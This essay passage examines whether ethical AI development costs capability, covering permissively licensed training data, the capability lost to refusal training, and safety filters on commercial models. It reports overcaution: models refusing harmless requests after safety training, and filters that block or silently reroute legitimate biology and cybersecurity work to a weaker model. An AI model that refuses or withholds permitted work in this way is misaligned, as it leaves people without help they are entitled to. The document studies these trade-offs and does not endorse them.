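Open licences are clearer, but most authors who chose them weren't thinking of language models. Some licences are "share-alike", meaning anyone who adapts the work must publish the result on the same terms. The GPT-NL team leaves such text out because a model might legally count as an adaptation. People also repost others' work under licences they have no right to grant. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) call this "license laundering" in *The Common Pile v0.1* and rejected several large collections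 because of it.

Fairly Trained, the non-profit that Ed Newton-Rex leads, certifies models that meet the stricter standards. A developer must own its training data, have a licence for it, or take it from the public domain, and can't rely on fair use. The certificate covers only the data, not the model's quality or behaviour. In 2024 Fairly Trained gave its first certificate for a language model to KL3M, from the legal technology company 273 Ventures. KL3M's makers exclude share-alike text, which rules out Wikipedia. Kandpal and colleagues describe the remaining text as almost exclusively government documents.

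### The cost of honouring opt-outs

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how much performance a model loses under the mildest standard. Their measure, the data compliance gap, is the difference in performance between a model trained on all crawled text and one trained only on text whose owners have not opted out, with everything else the same. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every page from sites that disallowed AI companies' crawlers in January 2025, which took out 8% of the tokens. Many of these owners had opted out only after a crawler copied their pages, so the filter was stricter than the opt-outs in force at the time of crawling.

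Fan and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on each version, using 100 billion tokens for each. Over ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the compliant model averaged 42.8, slightly higher than the 42.5 averaged by the model trained on everything.

The compliant model's lead comes from a single test, Winogrande, on which it scored 57.5 and the model trained on everything scored 52.2. Winogrande offers two ways to complete each sentence, so guessing would earn about 50. On the other nine tests, the model trained on everything averaged 41.4 and the compliant one 41.1. The difference is tiny with or without Winogrande. But testing models this small can miss a difference, because some of the tests are too hard for them. On CommonsenseQA, which has five choices per question, both models scored about 20, no better than guessing, so that test couldn't show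 which had learned more.

On narrower tests, though, the compliant model was noticeably worse at facts from tables, lists and databases. It was also worse at "adversarial" questions, in which someone has altered a claim to make it deceptive. Fan and colleagues think the missing maths, science and biomedical sites explain the trouble with tables, and that newspapers would have helped with the altered claims.

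To test particular subjects, the researchers took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the sites that had opted out. Adding medical sites such as WebMD and Healthline raised its score from 61.4 to 63.0 on questions about biomedical research, and from 44.5 to 46.9 on questions about public health and science. Adding the news sites, or the maths and science sites, made no consistent difference. This may be partly because the medical sites had more text. Among the fifty sites that lost the most pages, the medical ones had supplied about 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion from the news ones.

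Removing news publishers made little difference. Fan and colleagues trained another model from scratch without 1,158 of them, whether or not they had opted out, which removed a further 4% of the text. The model averaged 42.6, and did no worse on questions about politics or about facts that change over time. Other sites republish the news, so much of it stays in the collection. Before the opt-out filter, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a page from the *New York Times* website, and 0.267% did afterwards.

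Copies of articles on other sites help a model stay capable, but they bypass the owner's consent. The *Times* has told crawlers to stay away, but a developer who obeys will still train on its articles if someone has pasted them into a blog that allows crawling. Respecting the owner's wishes would mean finding and excluding those copies too. Fan and colleagues didn't measure how that would affect performance, so the small gap they found applies to a standard that still lets in a lot of text against its owners' wishes.

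### Comma, and the comparison with Llama

Kandpal and colleagues applied the stricter standard when they built the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including patents, court decisions, old books, scientific papers, code, and transcripts of over a million YouTube videos. They used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. These are the Comma models that Willison tried on facts about pelicans.

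Comma's shorter run came first on more than half of the tests when compared with models of the same size, including Meta's Llama 1, that other groups had trained on a trillion tokens of unlicensed text. It was strong on academic knowledge and programming but lagged on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations. The longer run was competitive with Llama 2 and other models trained on a similar budget.

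However, Llama 1 and 2 date from 2023, and Comma from 2025. In between, researchers learned a good deal about filtering text, mixing sources and finishing a training run on the best material, and Comma's developers used those methods. The better methods could have raised Comma's scores enough to offset any loss from poorer text, making the models look equal.

Kandpal and colleagues also ran a fairer test of the text itself, training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The Common Pile beat three other collections meant to contain only permitted text, including the one behind KL3M, on every test. That suggests the strictest rules weaken a model further, although the collections differ in many other ways. FineWeb, a carefully filtered web collection of unlicensed text, did best on most of the tests. The Common Pile beat it on two academic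 tests but did significantly worse on common sense. One likely cause is that the Common Pile has few personal blogs, tutorials, or pages about hobbies and sports, which people seldom publish with a licence.

Matching the 7-billion-parameter Llamas doesn't refute what OpenAI told the Lords, because those models weren't among the leading ones even when Meta released them. Kandpal and colleagues also included Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model of nearly the same size, and it beat Comma on most tests. They warn against treating this as a fair comparison, since Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as the longer Comma run. The results show that a developer with a 2023 budget can get roughly a 2023 model without unlicensed text, but the experiment didn't test whether the same is true of a 2026 budget and a 2026 model.

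### Manufactured text

A developer who runs short of permitted text can have a model write more. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) describe a collection of 211 billion tokens that combines openly licensed and public-domain text, what they call "risk-mitigated" text, and a good deal of model-generated (synthetic) text. With 1.7 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training, their model easily beat models trained on other permissive collections, averaged over ten tests. By the end of training, it had nearly caught up with models trained on the best web collections.

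"Risk-mitigated" means that a lawsuit is unlikely, not that anyone gave permission. Some of this text comes from government websites that state no licence, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that training on it would be fair use. Other pages were included because they contain a phrase such as "CC-BY-SA", the name of an open licence, and no phrase such as "all rights reserved". But the licence a page mentions may cover only one photograph. Kandpal and colleagues had this problem with a similar search, so they checked the thousand largest sites by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything.

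Nguyen and colleagues generated their synthetic text only from permitted text and only with models that have permissive licences. But a permissive licence on a model doesn't mean that its developer had permission to use the text it was trained on. Kandpal and colleagues avoid text written by language models because the law on relicensing it is unsettled.

The worked exercises, many of them synthetic, account for most of MixtureVitae's advantage in maths. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the MixtureVitae model got 53% right, while no model trained on the same number of tokens from the other collections got more than 6%. In a shorter run, leaving out the instruction and maths exercises cut the score from 47% to 3%. But a less scrupulous developer could add the same exercises to scraped web pages, so the comparison shows very little about how much a model is weakened by training only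 on permitted text.

Whether MixtureVitae counts as clean depends on why someone wants permission. It should reassure a company that fears being sued, which is its stated purpose. It does less for someone who thinks authors should have a say, because nobody asked the authors whose writing was used to train the models that generated its synthetic text. Some synthetic text avoids this problem, such as the dataset's maths problems from DeepMind, which an ordinary program produces from templates without learning from anyone's prose.

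### Two results from 2026

In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) trained TinyComma, a smaller relative of Comma. It has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on 169.5 billion tokens from the Common Pile. In their tests, it did better than other permissively trained models of about its size, but worse than the Comma models and the models trained on mixed text.

They built it as a brake on a stronger model. At each step, both models estimate how likely every possible next token is, and the method combines the estimates as

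*p* ∝ *p*(safe)^*w* × *p*(risky)^(1 − *w*),

where the safe model is TinyComma, the risky one is a larger model such as Llama 3.1 70B, and the weight *w* rises when the two disagree too much. Suppose there are only two possible next words. The larger model has memorised a novel and gives the novel's actual next word a 90% chance, while TinyComma gives it 1%. With equal weights, the chance falls to about 23%. The chance of copying ten such words in a row falls from about 35% to less than one in a million.

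Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the measurable gap in copying between the risky model and the safe one, and kept nearly all of the risky model's fluency and accuracy. This would satisfy a novelist who objects only to a chatbot reciting the book, but not one who objects to the training, because the risky model has already learned from the text.

In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) measured the effect of licence filtering in an analysis registered before the test. The task is to read a report of a medical trial and decide whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it, or made no significant difference. Li took Qwen3-4B, which was already pretrained, and trained it further on examples of this task. One version used all 2,657 available articles, and another used only the 1,431 that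 were in the public domain or under licences with no limits on commercial use, adaptation or relicensing.

The filtered version was 1.2 percentage points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 2.1 points. On 1,218 test questions, that is about 87 mistakes instead of 72. But the filter also removed 46% of the articles, so the loss may come from having fewer examples. Li reports no run on 1,431 randomly chosen articles, which would have separated the two explanations. The result also applies only to the last stage of training, since Qwen3's makers haven't published their pretraining text.

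A loss of this size may not matter much for a specialised tool. The model Li released, which trained on the filtered articles and could read longer passages, got 92.7% of the questions right. Gemma 4 31B, a model almost eight times as large with no special training for the task, got 87.5%.

### Why the gap could grow

The controlled pretraining experiments all used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models. Fan and colleagues note that larger models memorise more readily, so they could make better use of the rare facts in the excluded text. Their own models were also too small to test scientific and mathematical reasoning properly, so they may have missed a gap there.

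Larger models also need more text, and the supply of open text is small. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) puts the Common Pile at about 2 trillion tokens. To train on as many tokens as Qwen3 did, a developer would have to repeat all of it about 18 times. The longer Comma run already repeated some sources up to 16 times, and Kandpal and colleagues suspect that this weakened the model.

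The shortage is worse in other languages. Gienapp and colleagues found 112 billion German tokens in an existing open collection, kept 70 billion after applying stricter checks, and reached 155 billion by adding text from libraries, courts and archives. Almost half of the final collection is news, mostly from historical newspapers, and only 0.5% is scientific. Even very old text can have uncertain rights. For *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a set of models trained on Polish text from before 1918, the holding libraries stated that 93% of the documents from the Internet Archive were in the public domain, but these contained only 84% of the text from that source.

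Site owners are withdrawing permission. Major sites began adding OpenAI's crawler to their blocklists in mid-2023, and by April 2024 opt-outs covered 5–7% of the text in the main web collections. Fan and colleagues simulated the loss of the news publishers, but they did not simulate what would happen if the small sites that republish news also opted out.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller gap. On a broad set of factual questions, Fan and colleagues found the gap less prominent after longer training. More books come out of copyright every year. And if developers increasingly improve their models with exercises that a program can check, as they can in maths and programming, the quality of leading models will depend less on scraped prose. But a developer who insists on permission at every step would have trouble getting good exercises. Comma could write them, but it is a weak model,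 so its exercises would be weak too. Sloan's objection to synthetic text applies to exercises written by stronger models.

### Apertus and talkie

*Apertus* describes the largest attempt at a compliant model, a Swiss family of models trained on 15 trillion tokens in about 1,800 languages. The developers applied robots.txt exclusions retroactively, as Fan and colleagues did, and used a training method that makes it hard for the models to memorize long passages. The size of their dataset shows that an opt-out standard can supply over seven times as much text as the Common Pile holds.

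The Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, which trained Apertus with two universities, announced version 1.5 in July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that some users had called the original "unusable", and that the new version is closing the gap with its rivals but is still weak on key tasks. This is evidence that a compliant model can be a worse product, but poor evidence that compliance is the reason, because the universities also have far less money and fewer people for post-training than the companies they compete with.

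Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, is close to the "interesting experiment" that OpenAI described to the Lords. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* lists a twin model, with the same design and amount of training computation, for comparisons between old and modern text. Particle.news' *Talkie, a 13B 'Vintage' AI Trained on Pre-1931 Texts* reports that talkie trails the twin on benchmarks, though it keeps up in basic language understanding and numeracy. Errors in scanning old print appear to be a main cause. Better scanning could fix those errors, but it couldn't supply what people hadn't yet written in 1930, such as an explanation of how to program a computer.

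Even talkie depends partly on another model, because its makers improved the chat version by having a language model judge its answers. If that judge was trained on scraped text, as most capable models are, some of what it learned from that text also shaped talkie.

### The price of consent

Paying owners for their text would fill many of these gaps. Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that paying the people who wrote pretraining text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. Since building a leading system costs hundreds of millions, the text would cost more than everything else combined. But a developer could reuse the text for several generations of models without paying for all of it again each time.

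In 2025 Anthropic agreed to the largest payment to authors so far, $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It came to about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, or 3 cents a word for a book of 100,000 words. At that rate, 10 trillion words would cost $300 billion, which no developer could pay. But most people would value a forum post less than a page of a novel. At a hundredth of the rate, the bill would be $3 billion, about a tenth of what OpenAI was reportedly seeking from investors in September 2026.

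However, the settlement paid for Anthropic's piracy, not for authors' consent. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Under that ruling, a company could buy and scan a $20 copy of each of those books, for about $10 million in all, without asking any of the authors. Anthropic had done this with many other books. A developer who pays for permission is paying for something the law didn't require, at least in that court.

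Gienapp and colleagues consider it infeasible to get consent from the owner of every web page, because it is often hard to establish who wrote a page. A developer would have to negotiate with large publishers and either leave out everyone else's pages or guess whether it may use them. High fees would also favour the richest companies, since a university would find it harder to pay a publisher several million dollars.

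A developer buying text could start with whatever most improves its model. The data compliance gap can help identify that text, because it measures roughly how much a model loses without a given group of owners. On Fan and colleagues' figures, a developer should pay medical publishers before newspapers, even though the *New York Times* has brought one of the best-known lawsuits. Newspapers are in a weak bargaining position partly because other sites copy them, so a developer has little reason to pay for an article when much of what it reports is available elsewhere for free.

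## Whether training and filtering for good behaviour reduce capability

A developer that has paid for all its training text still has to stop the model from helping people make weapons. It trains the model to refuse such requests, which changes the model's parameters, and adds filters around the finished model, which leave the parameters unchanged. Refusal training can make a model worse at harmless tasks such as algebra. A filter doesn't reduce the model's abilities, but it can stop a customer from getting the model's answer.

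### How a model forgets

Many of a language model's parameters contribute to both refusing requests and doing algebra. During refusal training, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make those refusals more likely. Unless the developer adds a safeguard, the algorithm makes these adjustments regardless of their effect on algebra, and after enough of them the model may have lost some of its ability to do it.

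*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the alignment tax as the drop in a model's performance on harmless problems after safety training, with any gain counted as zero. In *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), one model's average score on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% before refusal training to 32.5% afterwards, which is a tax of 30.9 percentage points by this measure.

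Few earlier studies found losses this large. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of the alignment tax, which found that mild interventions didn't harm large models. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT did worse on some standard tests after training on human preferences, and OpenAI reduced the losses by mixing pretraining text back in. The same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that training for helpfulness and harmlessness weakened their small models but improved their large ones. Lin and colleagues (2024) reduced the tax by averaging a model's parameters from before and after the training. Most of this work measured training for helpfulness and harmlessness together, so it can't show how much refusals alone reduce capability.

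### Refusal training on reasoning models

Huang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of refusals. They used reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Their main model was s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had made by training an ordinary chat model on worked solutions. Huang and colleagues trained it further on 1,000 harmful requests with refusals, making five passes through the data. They compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every example has the same short line of thought and a flat refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before it responds.

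They tested the resulting models on competition maths (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of maths problems (MATH500). They also sent each model 1,000 harmful requests and counted the harmful answers.

| Version of the model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
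| Then trained on flat refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain instead | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on flat refusals made the model very safe but left it worse at all three tests than it had been before it was trained to reason. SafeChain reduced its average score by only 7.1 points, though the model still answered almost a third of the harmful requests.

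Two other 32-billion-parameter models, built from the same chat model, each lost about 15 points on GPQA after training on flat refusals. After training on SafeChain instead, the one that DeepSeek had trained on its R1 model's answers lost one point, and the share of requests it answered harmfully fell from 51% to 42%. The other, LIMO, lost 8 points and became no safer, with its share of harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

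Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when a developer trains for reasoning first and safety second. Their experiment supports a narrower claim because the training was crude. The safety training sets contained no harmless questions, and the run that taught flat refusals took about ten minutes on eight chips. A model trained 5,000 times on the same short thought may learn to stop reasoning early, which would ruin its performance on competition maths. The model may also have started refusing some of the test questions. Refusals are marked wrong, so a low score could mean either that the model has forgotten its chemistry or that it refuses to answer chemistry questions.

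The table also shows the reverse effect, in which reasoning training undoes refusals. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in Qwen3, a family of models whose users can switch reasoning on or off. With the parameters unchanged, switching it on raised the share of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The rise in the 8-billion-parameter model, from 18.3% to 20.0%, could be chance. A developer that teaches its model to reason may therefore have to repeat the refusal training afterwards, which risks losing some of the reasoning. However, Latif and colleagues repaired one 3-billion-parameter model with only 30 training prompts, and it kept most of its accuracy in maths.

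### Ways to reduce the loss

Xie and colleagues suspect that much of the damage comes from unfamiliar wording. Safety examples usually come from another model or from people, so a model that trains on them learns someone else's style as well as how to refuse. To avoid this, they first have the model rewrite each example in its own words. If a rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, they use the original example.

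Xie and colleagues tested rewritten refusals on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' model, which averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests. Training on the original flat refusals cut that to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten ones cut it to 48.7%. With R1-ACT, a set in which the model works through why a request is harmful, the average was 21.1% with the original version and 42.3% with the rewritten one. Rewriting helped much less with a third set, STAR-1 (40.7% and 44.1%), whose makers had already filtered it carefully. Even with the rewritten sets, the model lost between 9 and 15.5 points, which is far too much for a commercial product. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to get the model refusing. This suggests that it already recognised most harmful requests, and that much of the longer training may have damaged its reasoning for little benefit.

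Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, restrict training to parameter changes that make no difference on ordinary tasks. Suppose a layer of a model takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, and outputs 2*a* + *b*, and that *a* and *b* are always equal on ordinary tasks. Suppose also that unrestricted refusal training would raise the weight on *a* by 1, which would change the output for the ordinary input (1, 1) from 3 to 4. Niu and colleagues' method would instead raise the weight on *a* by 0.5 and lower the weight on *b* by 0.5. The output for (1, 1) would still be 3, but a harmful request that reaches the layer as (3, 1) would produce 8 instead of 7.

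In a real layer, the weights form a matrix *W* and the inputs from ordinary tasks form a matrix *K*. The method looks for a change Δ with Δ*K* = 0, because then

(*W* + Δ)*K* = *WK*,

and the layer's output on those tasks stays the same. Such changes make up the "null space" of the title. Niu and colleagues recorded *K* while the model worked on 1,000 questions about common sense, maths and code. Real inputs vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so the researchers ignore directions in which they hardly vary, and the protection is only approximate. Recording more questions protects more of the model's abilities but leaves less room for safety training.

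How much capability a model loses when it is trained for good behaviour depends heavily on how well the developer does the training. With one method, Qwen2.5-7B's average over seven tests of general ability rose slightly, from 58.9 to 59.1, while its rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 13.8% to 0.5%. Llama 3 8B's average fell from 43.6 to 43.0, and its largest loss was 2.9 points on a test of following instructions. An older method called Safe RLHF cut Qwen's score on a maths test from 74.8% to 44.6% and also made it answer more of the harmful requests.

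But the makers of both models had already trained them for safety. Before Niu and colleagues began, each model complied with under 1.5% of the requests in AdvBench, another set of harmful prompts. Their experiment therefore measured the capability lost by making fairly safe models safer. It could not detect any capability lost in the original safety training, because the "before" scores were taken after that training.

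Sun and colleagues started with much less safe models and used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from the scores its attempts receive. Another model scored the responses to harmful requests, giving points for reasoning about the danger, revealing nothing harmful, reaching an answer that matched the reasoning, and suggesting a safe alternative. The training also included maths and programming problems, scored on whether the answer was right or the code worked.

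Each update combines a step towards safety, *s*, with a step towards better reasoning, *r*. If the two steps conflict (their product *s*·*r* is negative), the method replaces the safety step with

*s* − (*s*·*r* / |*r*|²) *r*,

which removes the part that opposes the reasoning step. For example, if *r* is (1, 0) and *s* is (−2, 3), the new safety step is (0, 3). Niu and colleagues protect a fixed record of ordinary tasks, whereas this method checks for a conflict at every update.

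After safety training, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, and its average on five ability tests fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The ability average rose by 1.5 points in a smaller model and by 0.5 in a larger one. Those gains may come from the extra maths and programming practice the models received, which a less scrupulous developer could also provide. A fairer comparison would give another copy of each model the same practice without the safety training.

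Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blend the parameters of a pretrained model with those of the version its maker released after post-training, without any further training. In the simplest version, a parameter that was 0.2 before post-training and 0.6 afterwards becomes 0.4 in an equal blend. Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 42.4% on a hard test of general knowledge before post-training and 39.8% afterwards. The best blend beat the released version by more than 4 points, so it also beat the pretrained model.

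Post-training also made all of these models overconfident. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. On GPQA, post-training raised average confidence from about 40% to over 90% without a matching rise in accuracy. Blending restored some of the calibration. This overconfidence is a more serious fault than a few lower test scores, especially for anyone who wants an ethical model because they want an honest one.

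However, a blend also brings back some of the pretrained model's behaviour. Hu and colleagues found that toxic output increased as the blend moved closer to the pretrained model, though no blend was less safe than that model. The most accurate blends were close to half and half, so a developer that wants the extra accuracy has to check how many of the refusals remain. Hu and colleagues studied post-training as a whole, so their figures don't show the effect of refusals alone.

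The table compares each method with a more ordinary way of training the same model. The tests differ between rows, so figures can only be compared within a row.

| Method | Model | Before | Ordinary training | New method | Change that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting ordinary tasks (Niu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.9 | 44.3 | 59.1 | +0.2 |
| Protecting ordinary tasks (Niu and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 43.6 | 29.2 | 43.0 | −0.6 |
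| Rewriting flat refusals (Xie and colleagues) | s1.1-7B | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | −9.1 |
| Rewriting R1-ACT (Xie and colleagues) | s1.1-7B | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | −15.5 |
| Removing conflicts (Sun and colleagues) | DeepSeek distilled 7B | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 | −0.7 |
| Blending parameters (Hu and colleagues) | Gemma 3 12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | Over 43.8 | Over +1.4 |

Changes of less than a point mean little. AIME has only 30 problems, so one more mistake lowers Sun and colleagues' five-test average by 0.67 points, nearly all of the loss in their 7-billion-parameter model. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. An average can also hide a real loss on one test. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, a drop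 a programmer might well notice, while its other four scores stayed level or rose.

### What small models leave open

Most of these models have between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and the leading companies' models are probably much larger. Larger models might fare better, as they did for Bai and colleagues, but Hu and colleagues found the opposite with Gemma models. Post-training raised the general-knowledge scores of the two smallest by 3.0 and 1.9 points, and lowered those of the two largest by 2.6 and 1.6.

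Sun and colleagues also applied their training to DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that was among the best open-weight models when it came out in January 2025. Its score on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. This is some evidence that the loss of capability stays small in a large model, but a test of factual knowledge can easily miss the kind of damage Huang and colleagues found, which was to long chains of reasoning.

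The leading companies can also mix refusal training with other training instead of adding it in a short burst at the end, test the model along the way, and return to an earlier version if its maths gets worse. Their models could therefore lose almost no capability. They could also lose more than the models in these experiments did, because the companies want models that keep refusing over hours of work and under determined pressure, not only when given a list of harmful questions.

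The best evidence would be a comparison of two versions of a frontier model that differ only in refusal training. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) makes a similar comparison. The pretrained model averaged 73.7% on a set of exams and the released model 74.0%, so post-training made almost no difference. But that was one model, more than three years ago, and post-training includes more than refusals. Exams also don't resemble the long programming jobs that customers now give these models.

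### Refusals of harmless requests

Researchers measure false refusals with harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen program. Safety training raised the share of such requests that Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model refused from 4.7% to 47.7%, averaged over three sets. They then added harmless examples to the training and rewarded the model for answering them. This lowered the rate to 22.3%, but the average safety score on two tests also fell, from 99.0 to 96.1.

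That second version is still nearly five times as likely as the original to refuse a harmless request, and it may not be the version that kept its abilities so well. The safety scores reported with the 64.8 average match those of the version trained without harmless examples, so the small loss of ability probably belongs to that version, which refused almost half of the harmless requests. A customer would want the ability score and the refusal rate for the same model.

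In Sun and colleagues' comparison, the model trained on SafeChain refused least often. It turned down only 2% of the harmless requests, but its safety score was 59.3, not much higher than the original model's 51.7. Models in this comparison could easily achieve a low rate of false refusals by refusing almost nothing.

These percentages are much higher than in everyday use, because researchers choose confusing requests. Companies can measure false refusals on real traffic, where most requests look nothing like a threat. In 2025 Anthropic tested two filters aimed mainly at chemical weapons, one checking users' messages and the other checking Claude's replies. The filters raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. A more efficient version in January 2026 refused only 0.05% of traffic and used far less computing. Filters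 can also delay an answer, since some of the checking has to happen before the user sees it.

Those filters covered a narrow subject. Rates this low are much harder to achieve when a company wants to block most of a field of science, as Anthropic decided to do later in 2026.

### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, have the same parameters but different filters. Fable is available to everyone. When its filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy its abilities into another model, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as less capable and unable to complete the high-risk requests. Mythos lacks some of these filters, and only approved organisations can use it.

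Anthropic said at the launch that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the filters, and that in the rest Fable performed "effectively the same" as Mythos. It had made the filters cautious so that it could release the model quickly. If attackers are rare, most of the people whose requests are blocked must mean no harm. Suppose 4,000 of 100,000 sessions trigger the filters, and 100 sessions involve someone dangerous. Even if the filters catch all 100, the other 3,900 interruptions, or 97.5%, affect people who mean no harm. Some of these interruptions may not be mistakes, because the person may have asked for something that Anthropic would rather not give to strangers.

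Customers can't easily tell whether a model has lost an ability or the company is withholding it. In the programming blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recalls that when Fable 5 returned in July after the government's export ban, users insisted it had become dumber. Within a day, an outside testing firm found that the model's parameters had not changed and that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

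The next versions came out in September with a direct measurement. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives scores for both products on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model does programming jobs by typing commands into a computer:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% |
| Fable 5 | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 37.3% |

The filters reduced the score by 5.1 points, or about one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos could do. According to paddo, tasks unrelated to cybersecurity had triggered them. The gap would probably have been wider if Fable had refused the flagged tasks, because on this test Opus 4.8 took them over and could still finish some. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, any task that triggered the filters scored zero.

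The best rival in the table was 18.5 points behind Fable, so Anthropic could accept the 5.1-point loss from its filters and still have the better product. Fable had also gained 13.8 points since June, although some of that may be because the new filters are triggered less often. A company with a weaker model would find the same filters much harder to accept, because a 5.1-point loss would put it behind a rival that had trailed by 3 points.

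Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November. Both run on one underlying model, and both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Lost knowledge can't explain any of the difference between them, since anything missing from Fable's parameters would be missing from Mythos too. For the same reason, comparing them can't measure the effect of refusal training, because if post-training made the underlying model worse at maths, both products would be affected.

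When filters withhold an ability, the company can restore it without retraining the model. By September, Anthropic had adjusted the biology filters so that they reacted 85% less often to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. The new cybersecurity filters blocked 60% fewer harmless requests. Part of that reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable search for software vulnerabilities, which it had previously blocked. Neither percentage gives the false-refusal rate, which also depends on how often the original filters reacted to harmless requests.

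### Who loses the most

The filters affect some people much more than others, which an average over all sessions doesn't show. Someone who uses Fable to write contracts may never trigger one, but a biologist could trigger them all day, because at the launch Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. If biologists account for 2% of sessions and Opus answers in all of them, Anthropic can truthfully report that 98% of sessions are unaffected, even though the biologists have hardly used Fable.

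Users blocked by safety filters miss some of a model's most valuable work. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to carry genes into patients' cells in gene therapy. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, without being trained for the task. A researcher could use that ability to design a treatment, but a terrorist might use it to design a dangerous virus, and a filter that looks only at the request can't easily distinguish the two. Mythos 5.1 also designed proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of its designs worked, compared with a usual rate of 10–15%. To get ten working designs, a laboratory would have to make and test about 20 instead of 70 to 100.

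The cybersecurity filters mostly inconvenience defenders, if only because defenders outnumber attackers. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic still sends several other security tasks to its Opus models. These include penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its own systems, and scanning finished programs whose source code isn't available. A hospital may need such a scan to find out whether its old software is safe.

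Professionals can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. In September, only a set of American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was working with the American government to extend access to others in the United States and abroad. By November, Anthropic had expanded both programmes. They are still open to organisations, which suits a drug company better than a security researcher working alone.

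So the filters make Fable a worse product mainly for customers doing legitimate specialised work, and barely affect everyone else. Those specialists have the most to gain from a less scrupulous rival, but only if its model does their work better than the Opus model that answers them now.

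## Whether users choose the less scrupulous model when offered both

A biologist whose questions keep going to Opus has an obvious reason to try another company's model. Most users have no such reason, but the argument against waiting holds only if they leave too. It assumes that people choose a model by quality and price and ignore how its maker behaves. Surveys are a weak test of this assumption. Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015) point out in *The Socially Conscious Consumer?* that shoppers say they care deeply about sweatshops when surveyed, yet the market for goods that promise fair working conditions is small. Surveys measure stated preference, which is what people say they would choose, rather than revealed preference, which is what they choose when they have to give something up.

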